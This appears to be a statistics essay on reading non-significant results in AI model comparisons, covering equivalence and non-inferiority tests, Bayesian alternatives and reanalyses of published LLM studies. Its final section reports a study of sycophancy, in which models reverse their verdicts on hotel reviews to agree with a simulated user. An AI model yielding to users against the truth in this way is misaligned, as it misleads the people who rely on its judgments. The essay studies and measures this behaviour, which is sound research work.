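Showing that a method affects two models differently requires testing the difference between its effects, but researchers often test each model separately and compare which results are significant. Suppose a new training method raises one model's safety score by 5 points and another's by 2 points, each with a standard error of 2 points. The first gain is significant (p = 0.01) and the second is not (p = 0.32). The gains differ by 3 points, and if they are independent, the standard error of that difference is √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. The p-value for the difference is 0.29, so the data provide little evidence that the method affects the two models differently.

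Gelman and Stern (2006) illustrated the error of treating a difference in significance as a significant difference with two effects, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. They argued that even large differences between p-values can arise by chance, so the problem is not only that the 5% threshold is arbitrary. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on Gelman's blog, compares p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. Most researchers would call the first strong evidence and dismiss the second. The corresponding z-scores are 2.8 and 1.3, and if they came from two identical experiments, the difference between them would have a p-value of about 0.28.

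The remedy is to test the difference between the gains directly. If both models answered the same items before and after training, the evaluator can calculate each model's gain on every item and run a paired test on the two sets of gains.

### Absence of evidence

In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) object to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference. They describe a trial that compared the drug octreotide with injection treatment for bleeding veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited 100. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

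According to Altman and Bland, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result if the treatments differed by the amount the researchers considered worthwhile. The test's false-positive rate was also 5%, so a non-significant result was 95% likely whether the treatments differed by that amount or not at all. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1, and the lack of significance should not have changed anyone's belief about which was the case.

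Their other main example shows that small studies can each miss an effect that is clear when their results are combined. Only 5 of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had significant results, but together the trials showed a highly significant 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to recognize the treatment's value because most of the trials were non-significant. The same can happen with benchmarks. If A led B by 4 points on three separate sets of 200 items, with p = 0.13 each time, a reader might count three failures to find a difference. Combining the sets would give a p-value of about 0.008, provided that they were independent and the evaluators had not left out less favorable results.

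In a 2004 letter, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, the same two statisticians criticized researchers for concluding from a trial that removing children's adenoids does not prevent ear infections. The trial's confidence interval included an 18% absolute reduction in risk.

*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) was the American Statistical Association's first formal position on a specific matter of statistical practice. Three of its six principles bear directly on null results. First, scientific conclusions and policy decisions should not depend only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Second, a p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect, so a large one does not imply that an effect is absent or unimportant. Third, a large p-value is not in itself evidence for the null hypothesis, because many other hypotheses may fit the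 data equally well or better. For A and B, these hypotheses include every lead for A between 0 and 8 points. The drafters left out power to keep the statement simple, although some of them disagreed with that choice.

### The dispute over significance thresholds

Wasserstein, Schirm and Lazar (2019) went further than the ASA had. In *Moving to a World Beyond “p < 0.05”*, an editorial introducing 43 papers on the subject, they urge researchers to stop using the term "statistically significant" and variants such as "nonsignificant". They would keep p-values but report them as exact numbers. They argue that a label adds nothing to the number and makes readers see a sharp divide between results that hardly differ, such as p-values of 0.049 and 0.051. The label also encourages researchers to publish only significant results, which biases the literature. They warn against checking only whether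 a confidence interval includes zero, which would restore the same divide.

In the same year, 854 people signed a commentary in *Nature* that made a similar proposal. Ioannidis (2019), in *The Importance of Predefined Rules and Prespecified Statistical Analyses*, replied that many conclusions have to be yes or no, such as whether to license a drug. He considers the 5% threshold a weak filter that researchers can easily abuse, but thinks having no filter would be worse, because researchers could then present any result as an important signal and deny that a failed replication had refuted their claim. In his view, the commentary addresses unjustified claims of "no difference" but neglects unjustified claims of a difference. He recommends stricter filters that suit the field, and rules of interpretation that researchers fix before seeing the data.

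The president of the American Statistical Association (ASA) appointed a task force in 2019 because of concerns that readers might mistake the editorial for official policy. The *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* defends significance tests as important tools and says that thresholds help when someone has to act. It adds that any threshold used for a decision should reflect the study's goals and the consequences of a wrong decision. Mayo and Hand (2022), in *Statistical significance and its critics*, also defend thresholds and attribute the main criticisms to misunderstanding and misuse of the tests. Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, still objects to screening results by significance but does not consider p-values useless.

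The case for keeping thresholds is strongest when someone has to make a decision, but it does not justify the customary 5%. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to delay a new version of a model because it may be less safe than the old one. Missing a 4-point drop in safety may do far more harm than an unnecessary delay. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 before comparing the versions on 200 items with 14% discordance would increase the power to detect such a drop from 33% to 59%. But it would also produce a false alarm in 20% of comparisons where nothing had changed. Another option is to reverse the burden of proof and require evidence that the new version is not meaningfully worse. Hoenig and Heisey note that many people prefer this approach for product safety and environmental protection, where failing to notice a real harm is the more serious error.

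A significance threshold is less useful in a report that has many readers, who may face different decisions. Reporting the estimated difference, its confidence interval and the exact p-value lets them apply their own standards. A reader who sees only "no significant difference" cannot tell whether the interval was ±0.5 points or ±18 points.

### What every test holds fixed

All of these calculations assume fixed testing conditions. The interval for A and B does not account for changes to the prompt, the software that runs the benchmark or the company that hosts the model. Such changes can shift a score by more than 4 points.

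Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* examines how prompts and temperature affect scores on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. Four common software packages for running the benchmark use different prompts, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch found that these differences were not statistically significant and that repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much.

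This is also a null result, and it does not show that the prompt has no effect. If the highest and lowest scores each came from a single run, an unpaired 95% interval for the difference would be about −2 to +14 points. The variation between identical runs is more informative, because it shows that chance alone could explain the 6-point range. Whether the range came from the prompts or from chance, a gap of a few points between two models' GPQA Diamond scores in separate reports is weak evidence that one model is better.

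The effects are larger on SWE-bench Verified, where a model depends on its scaffold for tools and instructions. Epoch reports that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. With 500 tasks and scores around 70%, a gap of about 6 points would be significant in an unpaired test. Two models run in different scaffolds could therefore differ significantly only because of the scaffolds. Models that are 11 points apart could also show no difference if the weaker one had the better scaffold. Epoch recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models and the leading commercial products to find out how much a model can do.

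Another problem with SWE-bench Verified is that models may have seen its tasks during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated in this way. If some models saw more of the tasks than others, a gap in their scores may reflect memory as well as skill. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post by the same author, criticizes comparisons of headline scores that developers often produced under fundamentally different conditions.

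According to Epoch, the choice of hosting company matters most, especially for open models. It ran several of them on GPQA Diamond through different companies and averaged four runs for each. In The Decoder's reading of Epoch's chart (*AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*), GLM-4.6 scored from about 80% with some companies to below 40% with others. Part of this spread reflects unreliable service, because Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers, which it does not normally do when it publishes benchmark scores. Cut-off responses and length limits that were lower than advertised also contributed.

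One of these faults produced a false null result. Epoch tested gpt-oss at three levels of reasoning effort, but the setting was not passed correctly through the intermediary service OpenRouter to one host, Amazon Bedrock, so the model performed the same at all three levels there. Anyone who tested only on that host might have concluded that reasoning effort makes no difference, and adding more questions would have made that conclusion look more secure.

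If evaluators vary the testing conditions, they can include the resulting variation in scores in the uncertainty. Suppose that each model's score varies across reasonable setups with a standard deviation of 3 points, independently for A and B, and that the evaluators ran each model in one setup chosen at random. The standard error of A's lead would rise from 2.6 to √(2.6² + 3² + 3²), or 5.0 points, and the 95% interval would widen to about −6 to +14 points. Even with unlimited items, the interval could not be narrower than about ±8 points. Using the same setup for both models removes the part of the variation that they share, but a prompt or scaffold may still suit one model better than the other. To measure that effect, evaluators would have to run both models in several setups and check how much A's lead changes.

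## Testing whether two models perform alike

An ordinary significance test assumes two models are equal unless the data show otherwise, so a benchmark too small to detect a difference favors the claim that there is none. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the models' true scores differ by at least the equivalence margin, the largest difference considered too small to matter. The evaluator sets the margin before seeing the data and can claim equivalence only if the data are precise enough to reject that hypothesis. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends equivalence tests to scientists in general as a remedy for misreading non-significant results.

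### The two one-sided tests procedure

The standard equivalence test, known as TOST for "two one-sided tests", comes from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that the drug reaches the bloodstream in about the same amounts as the original. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, divided the null hypothesis into two parts, one for each direction in which the difference could exceed the margin. The researcher runs a one-sided test of each part at the 5% level and claims equivalence only after rejecting both parts.

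For A and B, the observed lead is 4 points and the paired standard error is 2.63 points. With a margin of 5 points, the tests are:

| Hypothesis to reject | z | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| B's true lead is 5 points or more | (4 + 5)/2.63 = 3.42 | 0.0003 |
| A's true lead is 5 points or more | (4 − 5)/2.63 = −0.38 | 0.35 |

The data rule out a 5-point lead for B but not for A. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a guide for psychologists, reports only the larger of the two p-values, because equivalence requires both tests to be significant. Here the larger p-value is 0.35, so the evaluator cannot claim equivalence.

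A confidence interval gives the same answer. The models are equivalent at the 5% level if the whole 90% interval for their difference lies inside the margin. For A and B, the interval is 4 ± 1.645 × 2.63, or −0.3 to +8.3 points, which extends past +5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves out 5% at one end. The two tests need no correction because the true difference can't be beyond both margins at once, so the probability of falsely claiming equivalence is at most 5%.

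The choice of level can decide a close case. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o mini, using listeners' ratings on a 5-point scale and a margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference was +0.002 to +0.229, so the models counted as equivalent. A 95% interval would run from about −0.02 to +0.25 and just reach the margin.

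Schuirmann, who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, wanted TOST to replace the practice of inferring equivalence from a non-significant result and adequate power. Under that practice, more precise data can make equivalence harder to establish. In his example, the margin is 20 units, the observed difference is 10 units, and there are 10 degrees of freedom. The older method leads to a conclusion of equivalence if the standard error is 6 but not if it is 2. TOST reverses both results, because only the more precise study rules out a difference of 20 units.

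### Four possible results

Lakens points out that an ordinary test and an equivalence test on the same data can have four combinations of results. With a 5-point margin and 14% of items discordant, they could look like this:

| Observed lead (points) | Items | 95% interval | 90% interval | Difference shown? | Equivalence shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | −1.3 to +3.3 | −0.9 to +2.9 | No | Yes |
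| 2 | 5,000 | +1.0 to +3.0 | +1.1 to +2.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 200 | +2.9 to +13.1 | +3.7 to +12.3 | Yes | No |
| 4 (A and B) | 200 | −1.2 to +9.2 | −0.3 to +8.3 | No | No |

A and B are in the last row, where the data show neither a difference nor equivalence. The 1-point lead on 1,000 items is also non-significant, but that comparison shows the models are within 5 points of each other. The 2-point lead on 5,000 items is statistically significant but too small to matter by the evaluator's standard. The 8-point lead is also significant, but the true difference may be smaller than 5 points.

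Undetermined results are common. Singh applied a 2-point margin to the 1,707 comparisons between models and their compressed versions. The published counts imply that about 71% showed neither a difference nor equivalence, 22% showed only a difference, and 6% showed only equivalence. Another 11 comparisons showed both. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None stated a margin in advance, and 10 used only words such as "negligible".

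In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model scored exactly the same as the original, but in 128 of those the two models disagreed on some items. In the most extreme case, they disagreed on 34% of 198 geography questions.

### Non-inferiority

A developer who replaces one model with another usually needs to show only that the new one is not meaningfully worse. A non-inferiority test, which is one half of TOST, addresses this claim. Its null hypothesis is that the new model is worse by at least the margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends the test when a new model has other advantages, such as lower cost, that its score does not reflect. A developer can also use it to support the claim that a new model is no less safe than the old one, although passing the test shows only that any loss of safety is smaller than the margin.

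Suppose A is the old model and B the new one. The relevant p-value is 0.35, and the one-sided 95% limit on A's lead is 8.3 points, so we cannot conclude that B is within 5 points of A. If A were the new model instead, the p-value would be 0.0003, and A would pass with any margin above 0.3 points. A difference that is non-significant in the ordinary test can therefore support replacing B with A, but not A with B.

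*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a stricter threshold. It tests non-inferiority at a one-sided level of 0.025, so the 95% interval, rather than the 90% one, has to exclude a loss as large as the margin. It uses a margin of 2 points and advises a smaller one where a wrong action would be much worse than a human review.

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) applied a non-inferiority test with a margin of 3 points to code-writing models on 542 tasks. It compared a version compressed to about 4 bits per parameter with the top version of the same model. After Holm correction across four model sizes, the p-value was below 0.001 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.051 for both the 1.5-billion and 7-billion models, so the test showed non-inferiority at the 5% level only for the 3-billion model. The two p-values of 0.051 are not evidence that compression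 did harm, and a somewhat larger set of tasks might have shown non-inferiority for those models too.

*Stateful CARS* (2026) tested a method for making AI agents follow policies, but it used only fifteen tasks, which was far too few. The researchers set a margin of 0.10 in average reward and ran six variants on the same tasks. Four failed the test because their intervals were wider than the margin. Two variants of one configuration shifted the reward by −0.133 and +0.133, which suggests that much of the result was noise. The researchers concluded that they could not certify non-inferiority and would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks.

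Models can become much less safe over a series of versions even if each is non-inferior to the one before. If each of five new versions were 1.5 points worse than the last, each could pass a test with a 2-point margin, but the fifth would be 7.5 points worse than the original. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) similarly warns that a limit on the effect of a single step does not limit the total effect of many steps. A developer can avoid this by comparing every new version with the same reference model.

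### Sample sizes for equivalence

Lakens gives a sample-size formula for two equal models. For paired pass/fail items, with discordance rate d and margin m, it becomes

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × d/m² = 8.56 × d/m²

The 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% tests. The 1.28 comes from the 80% power, because two equal models can fail the test by having an observed gap that is too large in either direction. The 20% chance of failure is therefore 10% on each side. A non-inferiority test can fail on only one side, so 0.84 replaces 1.28. At 14% discordance, the numbers of items for 80% power are:

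| Margin (points) | Equivalence | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 480 | 350 |
| 3 | 1,330 | 960 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 2,160 |
| 1 | 12,000 | 8,660 |

With 200 items, the test would show A and B to be equivalent within 5 points only about 19% of the time, even if their true scores were identical. With a margin below about 4.4 points, it could never show equivalence, because the 90% interval would extend past the margin even if their observed scores were equal.

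These numbers apply when the models are exactly equal. If the true difference were 1 point, showing equivalence within 2 points would take about 8,650 items instead of 3,000. A non-inferiority test needs fewer items if the new model is truly better. If it were 2 points better than the old one, about 180 items would be enough for a 5-point margin.

Singh's published tables give 2,164 items for an equivalence test with a 2-point margin at 14% discordance. They use a z-value of 0.84 where Lakens's formula uses 1.28, so 2,164 is the right number for a non-inferiority test but gives an equivalence test only about 60% power. By Lakens's formula, showing equivalence takes about 9% more items than detecting a difference at the same margin. Using 0.84 leads Singh to say it takes fewer.

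### Choosing the margin

A slightly wider margin can reverse the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. Five pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten did with a margin of 0.03.

Schuirmann thought that experts in the subject, not statisticians, should set the margin. For a safety benchmark, they would have to consider how much harm an undetected loss could do. Model A fails 16% of the alignment questions, so with a 5-point margin, a replacement that failed almost 21% could count as equivalent. If A failed only 1%, a replacement that failed nearly six times as often could count as equivalent under the same margin. Tests for rare harmful behavior therefore need a much smaller margin, which requires far more prompts.

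Many recent margins have a weaker basis. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested eight models for equivalence on 62 questions each. It used a margin of 5 points because these models differed from a more accurate group by 30 to 48 points. That comparison shows that 5 points is relatively small, but not that a user could ignore it. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters usually disagree by more than that. But raters' disagreements about single translations partly cancel in an average, so an average difference of 3 points may still matter. Both studies also reported results for other margins, so readers can apply their own.

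When there is no practical or theoretical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has adequate power to rule out. With 200 items and 14% discordance, that would be 7.7 points. Using fewer items would widen the margin, which makes this a poor rule for safety claims. Lakens acknowledges that this margin reflects the researchers' resources and that smaller effects may still matter to others.

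Choosing the margin after seeing the data can defeat the purpose of the test. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, describe a researcher who always sets the margin just beyond the end of the confidence interval and so would claim equivalence whatever the true difference. For A and B, a margin of 8.4 points would be enough to claim equivalence this way.

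The margin should not depend on the results. Campbell and Gustafson describe a trial of the inhaled insulin Afrezza whose sponsor had not set a non-inferiority margin. The FDA still accepted the drug as non-inferior, because insulin trials had a standard margin of 0.4 percentage points of HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, and the confidence interval ended at 0.3. A margin set in advance can still be unreasonable. The makers of ximelagatran, a drug to prevent strokes, chose a margin of 2 percentage points before their trials, and both trials met it. The FDA's advisers judged the margin too generous, and the agency refused approval, partly because of possible liver damage.

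European drug regulators have advised that researchers may narrow a margin after seeing the results but not widen it. Campbell and Gustafson object that this would reward anyone who began with the widest possible margin and then narrowed it to fit the results. A reviewer of *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on tool-using language models, suggested a margin of 7 points after the researchers had seen the main results. All five comparisons passed, but the researchers cautiously labeled the analysis exploratory.

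Evaluators who can't justify a particular margin can report the smallest one that the data support. For A and B, this is 8.3 points, the end of the 90% interval farther from zero. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that reporting this margin is more useful than giving a verdict at a fixed one, because readers can compare it with the standard their own decision requires. The reported margin is valid if the researcher fixes the confidence level in advance. Koobs and Koning also give a version that lets the reader choose the level afterward, using a newer measure of evidence called an e-value.

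Their proposal is sound as long as nobody treats the bound as proof of equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* reports such bounds but claims only that the data exclude larger effects. One of its bounds was ±0.427 standard deviations, which the paper calls too wide to support a conclusion.

### Bayesian alternatives

Bayesian methods give the probability that the models are equivalent, which neither kind of significance test provides. They start with a prior, which describes how likely each possible difference was before the data, and update it with the data to get a posterior. With a flat prior, which treats all possible differences as equally likely, the probability that A is truly better than B is about 0.93, and the probability that the gap is smaller than 5 points is about 0.65. The remaining 0.35 matches the p-value from TOST because almost all of it is the probability that A leads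 by more than 5 points.

Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, urge machine-learning researchers to abandon significance tests for probabilities like these. One of the authors is Demšar, whose 2006 paper had recommended the Friedman test. They define a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), a range of differences small enough to ignore, and calculate how much of the posterior lies inside it and on either side. For classifiers, they use a range of ±1 percentage point. With a flat prior, the results for A and B would be:

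| Region (points) | A practically better | Practically equivalent | B practically better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 87% | 10% | 3% |
| ±5 | 35% | 65% | < 0.1% |

The region has the same role as an equivalence margin and is just as hard to justify. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016), which also uses ±1 point, says that no limits are uniquely correct.

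One common rule declares two models equivalent if the 95% highest density interval, the shortest range containing 95% of the posterior, lies entirely inside the region. It declares them different if the interval lies entirely outside, and otherwise leaves the question open. The comparison of A and B would be undecided with a region of ±5 points. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) criticizes the rule because it treats an interval that almost fits inside the region the same as one spread evenly across its edge. Reporting the posterior probabilities avoids this problem.

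A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio in which at least one hypothesis covers a range of possible gaps. To test for equality, the evaluator divides the probability of the observed result if the models are equal by its probability under a prior for the gap if they are not. The answer can depend heavily on how large a gap the second hypothesis expects. The table below uses normal priors centered on zero with different standard deviations. The last two columns use the same priors without giving exact equality any special weight:

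| Standard deviation of prior (points) | Bayes factor for equality | Chance of a gap under 5 points, before the data | After the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 99% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 68% | 79% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 38% | 69% |
| 20 | 2.5 | 20% | 66% |
| 50 | 6.0 | 8% | 65% |

With a narrow prior, the data count slightly against equality. With a very wide prior, they favor equality by 6 to 1, because that prior puts most of its probability on gaps much larger than the one observed. An evaluator who chose a wide prior to seem neutral would therefore get evidence for equality from the same 200 items. The probability of a gap under 5 points is more stable for wide priors, settling at about 65%. *A new Bayesian two-sample t-test for effect size estimation under uncertainty* (2019) makes the same general point, that Bayes factors are more sensitive to the prior than Bayesian estimates.

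Narrow priors can mislead in either method. In the first row, the prior already assumed that A and B were practically equivalent, but a reader who saw only the final 99% might conclude that the benchmark had shown this. Evaluators should base the prior on gaps between similar models in earlier comparisons, and report how the answer changes under other reasonable priors.

In simulations, *re:Linde et al. (2021)* (2021) found that researchers could adjust Bayes factors, the ROPE rule and equivalence tests to declare equivalence almost equally often. With the same margin and sample size, the methods differed mainly in how much evidence they required by default. Switching methods is therefore no substitute for more benchmark items or a well-justified margin.

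## Published non-significant results re-examined

Papers that compare AI models often report a non-significant p-value without the confidence interval needed to interpret it. Readers can usually calculate that interval from the published figures, and can sometimes run a better test. Reanalyzing five studies from 2025 and 2026 in this way supports some of their conclusions and undermines others.

### A home advantage hidden by noise

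Some companies build "sovereign" language models for a particular country. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models know their own country better. Ten models answered 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages, on topics such as society, history and geography. The researchers averaged each model's accuracy in each language over five runs, which gave 60 scores. Ten were for a model's home language (Korean for Naver's HyperClovaX, for example) and 50 were for other languages.

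The models averaged 77.33% in their home language and 64.95% elsewhere. An unpaired t-test gave t = 1.72 and p = 0.108. Dividing the 12.4-point difference by t gives a standard error of 7.2 points. The resulting 95% interval runs from about −3 to +28 points, so the data are consistent with either no home advantage or a very large one.

Chae and colleagues interpret this result well. They warn against reading too much into it because there were few home scores, each model contributed several scores, and the questions were not equally hard in every language. The published scores are detailed enough to correct for the last two problems. Average accuracy was 93% on the English questions and 48% on the Thai ones, and the models' own averages ranged from 49% to 89%. The t-test counts all of this variation as noise. A regression with one term for each model and one for each language removes it,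 much as repeated-measures ANOVA removes differences between items:

| Analysis | Home advantage (points) | 95% interval (recalculated) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published t-test | 12.4 | −3 to +28 | 0.108 |
| Recalculated with model and language terms | 10.0 | +4 to +16 | 0.001 |
| Same, without GPT-4o and Llama 3 | 14.2 | +9 to +20 | < 0.001 |

The last row leaves out two American models that the study includes as non-sovereign baselines. The t-test counted their English scores as home scores, although GPT-4o scored 100% in English and had no room to show an advantage. Seven of the eight remaining models did better in their home language than predicted from their own average and the difficulty of the questions. Some of the eight share a developer or a base model, so the p-values may be somewhat too small, but a test with one number per model still gives a p-value of about 0.007.

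This home advantage is compatible with the study's main finding, that sovereign models often do worse than foreign ones on questions about their own country. In Korean, HyperClovaX did much better than its scores in other languages would predict, but GPT-4o still beat it by 16 points.

### Moral reasoning and the effect of prompts

Chae and colleagues did not base their conclusions on the non-significant test, but Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) use non-significant results as evidence for a theory in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*. They gave 13 models six moral dilemmas, using three kinds of prompt: a direct question, an instruction to reason step by step, and an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. An AI judge assigned each response to one of the six stages in Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which range from avoiding punishment to following universal ethical principles.

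The judge placed 86% of the responses in the top two stages, whereas about half of people are at stage 4. Kasat and colleagues argue that the models have learned to sound morally mature without going through the development that produces such reasoning in people. They argue in part that genuine reasoning should vary with the prompt. A Friedman test found no significant difference across the three prompts (p = 0.15), and they concluded that this style of reasoning is "baked in, not prompted out".

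However, the average stage rose from 5.20 with the direct question to 5.61 with the philosopher prompt. This rise is about two-fifths of the gap between the lowest and highest averages among the 13 models, which were 5.00 and 6.00. It is also about half a standard deviation, based on the spread implied by the published stage counts. That is close to the 0.55 the study reports for the effect of model size, which was significant.

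The paper doesn't report a confidence interval for the shift. If a paired t-test of these two prompts across the 13 models also gave p = 0.15, the 95% interval would be about −0.2 to +1.0 stages, so the effect could be as large as the gap between the lowest- and highest-scoring models. The scale also stops at 6, which leaves little room for any prompt to raise the average. Most responses fall in the top two stages whatever the prompt, but the data don't show that the prompt makes no difference.

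Kasat and colleagues also report that the type of training (general, coding or reasoning) has no significant effect of its own, with p = 0.065 in an ANOVA on 234 observations. A recalculation from that p-value suggests that training type explains 2.4% of the variation that model size does not account for, with a 95% interval from 0 to about 7%. The equivalent figure for model size is 5%, which is within that interval, so the analysis cannot show that training type matters less than size.

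The ANOVA has the same flaw as the one in the code-generation study. Size and training type are properties of a model, but each of the 13 models contributed 18 observations, one for every combination of dilemma and prompt. The researchers describe each model's responses as nearly the same across dilemmas. Even if the correlation between two observations from one model were only 0.1, the design effect would be 2.7. The p-values would then rise to roughly 0.2 for size and 0.4 for training type, so the study may not have established an effect of size either.

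### Similar grades and similar quality

*A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (Jukiewicz, 2025) used a large sample. Eighteen models graded 6,081 answers from an introductory programming course as 0, 0.5 or 1. After a significant Friedman test, Jukiewicz compared all 153 pairs of models with Holm correction. All but seven pairs differed significantly. Jukiewicz concluded that the models in those seven pairs have "comparable evaluation quality" and that most of the others differ in quality, which would allow a clear ranking.

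The seven non-significant differences are estimated precisely. Within each pair, the average grades differ by at most 0.011, and an unpaired calculation from the published means and standard deviations puts every 95% confidence interval within ±0.03. These intervals are probably too wide because the models graded the same answers and tended to agree, although accounting for the grouping of answers by student or question could widen them. If Jukiewicz had set a margin of 0.03 in advance, all seven pairs would have passed an equivalence test for average grade.

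Similar average grades show only that two models are about equally strict. Two graders could give the same average while awarding full marks to different students. Agreement with the teachers' grades is a better measure of quality, and the study reports it separately as an intraclass correlation for each model. The correlation ranges from 0.20 to 0.47 and differs by no more than 0.016 within any of the seven pairs. The models in each pair may well be similar in quality, but the evidence for this is the agreement figures, not the non-significant tests.

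A significant difference in grades also does not show a difference in quality. In the study, DeepSeek-chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave significantly different grades, but their agreement with teachers was almost identical, at 0.395 and 0.394. The tests therefore do not support ranking the models by quality.

Even within the seven pairs, the choice of model can affect a student's grade. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave nearly the same average grade (0.511 and 0.506), but GPT-4o gave half marks to 17% of answers and Flash-Lite to 28%, so the two models must have graded at least 670 answers differently.

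Jukiewicz also states that models from the same company differed less often in the pairwise tests. The published list of pairs contradicts this, since all seven non-significant pairs combine models from different companies and all 42 same-company pairs differed significantly.

### How many responses it takes to look different

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare what models write instead of how they score. To compare two models on a prompt, their method works as follows:

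1. Collect k responses from each model.
2. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Measure how similar the first model's responses are to each other, and how similar they are to the second model's responses.
4. Calculate ω, the discrepancy between these two sets of similarities.
5. Run a permutation test on ω, shuffling the responses between the two models.

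With GPT-4 as the reference, only two models, SmolLM and Llama 3.1, gave significantly different responses. Rauba and colleagues summarize this as "Most models align". Elsewhere they explain more carefully that a non-significant result means the test detected no shift in meaning, not that the distributions are identical, and that the finding of two models depends on the number of responses collected. Their description of the comparison gives that number only as k, so a reader cannot work out how large a difference the test would have missed.

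Another experiment in the paper gives a rough idea of the smallest difference the test could detect. The researchers asked nine models a healthcare question, with and without an instruction to play one of eight roles, such as a doctor or a comedian. In the 72 comparisons, the smallest significant ω was 0.24 and the largest non-significant one was 0.28, so the detection limit seems to have been around 0.25. If the comparison with GPT-4 used a similar number of responses, a model could have differed from GPT-4 by nearly that much without the difference being significant.

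Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many responses. With enough responses, nearly every model would probably differ significantly from GPT-4, so the number of models that appear to align depends largely on how many responses the researchers collected.

In the role-playing experiment, none of the four medical roles changed GPT-4's responses significantly, and Rauba and colleagues take this as a sign of stability. Phi-3-mini, a much smaller model, also showed no significant change for any of the eight roles, medical or not, yet they describe the smaller models as variable. For the medical roles, ω was 0.20 to 0.25 for GPT-4 and 0.16 to 0.25 for Phi-3-mini. A shift takes more samples to detect when a model's responses vary a lot from one attempt to the next, so a non-significant result can come from an erratic model as well as a steady one.

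### Sycophancy and the ceiling

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) tested six models on 200 hotel reviews, half of them fabricated. The models judged whether each review was truthful or deceptive. In one condition, a simulated user contradicted the model's first verdict and asked it to reconsider. The main measure was the share of reviews that a model called truthful.

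This share was significantly higher under pressure than with a single question for five of the six models. For the sixth, GPT-4.1, it rose from 92.5% to 96.5%, and the paper reports p = 0.126 and an interval from −1.1 to +9.1 points. Recalculating the unpaired test from the two percentages gives p of about 0.08 and an interval from −0.5 to +8.5 points, so the difference is still non-significant.

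Jittham suggests that GPT-4.1 had little room to rise because it already called 92.5% of reviews truthful, rather than that it resisted pressure. The figures support this. According to the paper's power analysis, 200 reviews give 80% power to detect a standardized difference of 0.28. Starting from 92.5%, that is a rise of about 5.6 points, or three-quarters of the 7.5 points available. GPT-4.1 also had the largest relative change, as its odds of calling a review truthful rose by a factor of 2.2, compared with 1.6 to 2.0 for the other five models.

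The paper also reports power of 0.42 to 0.80 for the single-model tests. These figures appear to have been calculated by treating the observed effects as the true ones. If so, they add little to the p-values, which is the weakness Hoenig and Heisey described.

A more serious problem is that the published figures for GPT-4.1 conflict. Under pressure, it reversed 31 of its 200 verdicts. When asked only once, it called 15 reviews deceptive. If its first verdicts were the same under pressure, at most 15 reversals could have been from deceptive to truthful, and at least 16 must have been from truthful to deceptive. The share called truthful would then have fallen, but the published share rose by 4 points. The figures are consistent only if GPT-4.1 initially called at least 24 reviews deceptive in the pressure condition. That would be surprising, since the first question was identical in both conditions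 and the temperature was zero. Only the item-level results could resolve the conflict.

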